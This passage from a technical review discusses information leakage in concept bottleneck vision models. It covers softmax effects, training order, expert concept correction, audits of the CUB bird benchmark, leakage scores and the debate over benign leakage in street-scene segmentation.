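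The raw scores may have contained unnamed information that the softmax removed. The softmax does compress differences between high values. If the only other channels were two at −4, wheel scores of 2 and 3 would become 0.995 and 0.998, which are much harder to tell apart. The softmax also removes the overall level of the scores. Scores of 4, 3 and 3 give the same shares as scores of −8, −9 and −9, which are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

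But the softmax also removes legitimate information. The 59 part shares must add up to 1 even on plain asphalt, where none of the parts is present. A network that can't represent "no part here" will have trouble with roads and sidewalks, however faithful its channels are. The raw scores can represent it through a low overall level, but the concept loss doesn't depend on that level, so the concept training didn't give it this meaning. A network that relies on the level is using unlabeled information, even if the information is harmless.

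Another possibility is that the softmax makes training harder. Koh and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect in their jointly trained bird network, where squeezing each concept score between 0 and 1 raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that this hampers optimization. In joint training, the corrections to the concept layers pass back through the squeezing function, which can make them very small. This can't have happened in the street-scene network, because its detectors were frozen, but the downstream layers still had to learn from inputs that were mostly close to zero, which may have slowed their training.

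The unsupervised bottlenecks also use a softmax, and the best one after the pyramid almost matched PSPNet, which is evidence against a general training problem. Later layers can evidently learn from on-off channels that suit the task. The most likely explanation for the 43.0% is that the shares of the named concepts contain too little of the information the task needs, while the raw scores contain more. How much of the difference is leakage remains uncertain. A cleaner test would switch each channel on or off at its own threshold, with any number on at once, and retrain the downstream layers. This would preserve "no part here" but remove the exact values.

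### Training order and leakage

The order of training partly determines how easily a network leaks. As before, f predicts the concepts and g predicts the output from them. The table shows the three orders that Koh and colleagues compared, with the errors on their two tasks: naming bird species and grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3.

| Training order | What g learns from | Can the task change f? | Species error | Arthritis RMSE |
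|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | No | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts | No | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Predicted concepts | Yes | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | – | – | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Independent training allows the least leakage. If g has only received "wheel" or "no wheel" as input, it can't have learned that a wheel value of 2 means a car and 3 a bus. In sequential training, g can learn this if the wheel channel's values already differ between cars and buses. In joint training, the task loss can make them differ.

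On the bird photographs, joint training lowered the species error by 4.4 points compared with sequential training, and the concept error fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.1%. The low concept error doesn't rule out leakage, because it measures only whether a value is on the right side of a threshold, and by that measure the wheel channel in the example would have no error.

The 2019 street-scene network was trained sequentially, but the segmentation task had already shaped the host's features, so the detectors were built on features that contained a lot of information about the classes. SIAM, the landscape network, was trained jointly, except for a version with frozen attribute layers, which was trained sequentially. Neither team could easily have trained g independently, because that requires images with both concept labels and task labels, and neither had any.

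### Correcting concepts instead of deleting them

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a person could improve predictions by correcting the concepts. They simulated a perfect expert by replacing the predicted values with the labelled ones and running g again.

The knee data had 36,369 examples with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Correcting just two concepts lowered the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird data, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the part was visible. They corrected these groups in random order, and accuracy improved substantially, but usually only after several groups.

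Independent training benefited most from corrections. On the knee task, it did slightly worse than the other two training methods without corrections, but better than both when all ten concepts were corrected, because its label predictor had been trained on true concept values. When Koh and colleagues lowered the weight of the concept loss on the knee task from 1 to 0.01, however, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Corrections didn't improve the jointly trained bird network either.

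The bird network passed raw scores to g, so no number obviously meant "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each attribute's scores for present and the 5th for absent. In the wheel example, the 95th percentile would probably be the value for a bus. When the network passed probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but accuracy without them was lower.

On the knee data, corrections were less effective with a linear g than with a three-layer one, even though the two had similar accuracy before any corrections. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. The result matters for networks such as SIAM and ScenarioNet, whose linear readout is easy to interpret but may make their predictions harder to correct.

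These tests assume an expert who makes no mistakes. The bird attributes also came from a majority vote over each species, so all crows are labeled as having black wings if most of them are. A correction therefore gives the network some information about the species as well as about the bird in the photograph.

Correcting a channel's value tests whether the later layers use it in the sense of its name, while deleting it tests only whether the output depends on it. Losch and colleagues showed this dependence for the car channels by deleting the evidence for cars. The leaking wheel channel would also pass a deletion test, because deleting it would harm the recognition of both cars and buses, though it could easily fail a correction test. Correction requires true concept values, but the 100 images of Cityscapes-Parts would be enough for a small trial with street scenes.

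### Where the bird networks get their accuracy

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two 2021 studies that made leakage a central concern in this field. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's own features. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that graded concept values let later layers use information about other concepts and the task.

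Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured this effect in the bird networks. They first trained classifiers on the attributes people marked in each photograph. The best one identified species with 37.5% accuracy, whereas common concept bottlenecks exceed 70%. Only one person marked each photograph, so the labels are noisy and 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the networks use much more than the attributes.

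The majority vote partly explains this, because it gives every photograph of a species the same 112 values. These values disagree with the annotations for the individual photograph in about 18% of cases. A network can predict all 112 correctly by recognizing the species and outputting that species' attributes, including leg colour when the legs aren't visible.

Saralajew and colleagues then varied how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They trained the concepts without the species task, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to the scores. For the last row of the table, they trained the concepts and the species task jointly.

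| What one concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels, joint training | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting the scores to patches of 33 × 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by 29 points and concept accuracy by only 5. Joint training recovered 12 points of species accuracy but lowered concept accuracy by 20, as one would expect if training on the task pushed the scores away from their concepts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because changing the patch size also meant changing the network.

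Rounding each score to 0 or 1, a common remedy, barely helped with the species-level labels. It lowered the accuracy of identifying species from an ordinary concept bottleneck's scores only from 69.0% to 68.5%, because 112 zeros and ones are enough to identify 200 species. With labels for individual photographs, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

Even with small patches, a score didn't always come from the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, scores for head attributes peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but scores for body attributes peaked near the body in only 18%. The network often used the head instead, because the head identifies the species well. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

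The street-scene detectors have an advantage here because they learned from outlined regions, so training would have penalized a wheel detector for responding to a whole car. But after the pyramid, each location also receives averages over the whole picture, which gives every channel access to evidence far from its concept. Saralajew and colleagues' results suggest that this is a major route for leakage, although none of these studies reports repeating their experiment on street scenes.

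### Leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues turned their definition into a score. For concept i, let c_i be the true value, ĉ_i the predicted value and y the correct answer. The leakage about the task is

CTL_i = max(0, (I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)) / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose half the vehicles are cars and half are buses, and all have wheels. Knowing that there is a wheel then doesn't help to tell them apart, while the exact wheel value settles the question. The score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. A similar score compares pairs of concepts and subtracts their true correlation.

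One pair of networks shows why such a score is useful. Both learned to classify synthetic images of simple shapes, and both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. They differed only in the weight of the concept loss, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. When Parisini and colleagues replaced all the concept values with the true ones, the first network's task accuracy stayed perfect and the second's fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks without any such corrections. Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and the harm done by corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and it was 0.72 on the bird dataset.

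They also found that giving the concept loss more weight reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. This helps less when the network passes on raw scores, as the street-scene bottleneck does.

Other researchers measure leakage by testing how well the answer can be predicted from only the concepts that should be irrelevant to it. Losch and colleagues did something similar in 2019. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends the leakage test to the whole bottleneck. Its score starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer and compares how informative the predicted and true concept values are about the answer.

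A low leakage score doesn't make a network trustworthy. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052, while a design called ECBM had only 0.002. But ECBM scored low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The score also treats the labels as the truth, so it can't detect species information already in the bird labels. It also requires estimating mutual information, which is difficult for complex data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier behind it.

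### Segmentation since the street-scene networks

This newer research is mostly about classifying whole images, so it gives no updated figure for how much a concept bottleneck reduces segmentation performance. The closest work is *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which uses segmentation to test whether a classifier finds its concepts in the right place. Its maps of whole objects reached an mIoU of 60.2% on ImageNet, compared with 57.1% for an earlier method. Its maps of individual concepts scored about 1.5 points higher than the earlier method's 46.2%.

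These figures measure how well the maps match outlined regions. They aren't comparable with the mIoU of a street-scene network, whose output is a segmentation, and they don't measure the effect of changing a concept. The paper also warns that accurate object maps are not enough for a reliable concept bottleneck. A map can cover exactly the right pixels while its values still leak information beyond the named concept.

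### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a network limited to the listed concepts can't use anything else in the image, however important. The vintage tram that SIAM underrated is an example. Such a network needs other information to be accurate, and the question is how to provide it without making the concepts useless.

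He calls leakage benign if the unnamed information supplies what the concepts lack and each concept keeps its own information in a known place, so that a person can change it without disturbing the rest. The simplest design puts separate unnamed channels next to the named ones. The risk is that the unnamed channels also carry evidence about the named concepts, as Koh and colleagues saw in side channels.

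Espinosa Zarlenga's solution is an additional training loss:

L_int = L_task(g(c, r), y)

Here c stands for the true concepts, r for the unnamed values and y for the correct answer. The loss trains g to give the correct answer when someone has corrected every concept. This encourages the network to take information about the concepts from their own channels and to use the unnamed channels for everything else.

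He tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A network with the same 22 attributes and 500 unnamed channels reached 73.3%, predicted the attributes about as well, and improved when he corrected them. It also used the attributes similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five channels with the greatest weight for each species were the same in both networks. Two independently trained bottlenecks shared 4.5, while a version with unnamed channels but without the new loss shared only 2.0.

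This is strong evidence that corrections can still be useful when a network has unnamed channels, but weaker evidence that the network remains interpretable. The unnamed channels raised accuracy by nearly 26 points, and reading the 22 attributes doesn't explain any of that gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck can't explain more than its concepts either, and is less accurate. That is true, but readers of a strict bottleneck know that nothing outside it affected the answer.

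The disagreement is partly about the intended use. Parisini and colleagues describe a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy and encodes evidence of metastases in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could unknowingly erase that evidence. Separate unnamed channels would reduce this danger, but the doctor still wouldn't know what they contain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a network learn misleading shortcuts, but regards this as a problem of deep networks in general. Saralajew and colleagues take a middle position. They don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy, but they want researchers to identify the source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

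For street scenes, one could add a few unnamed channels to the 70 named ones after the pyramid and measure how much mIoU they recover. This would resemble the remainder that Zhou and colleagues report when they explain a scene classifier through named concepts. But L_int needs images with both concept and class labels, and Cityscapes-Parts provides only 100 of them. Adding unnamed channels also wouldn't stop the named ones from leaking, because the downstream layers would still receive the named channels' exact values.
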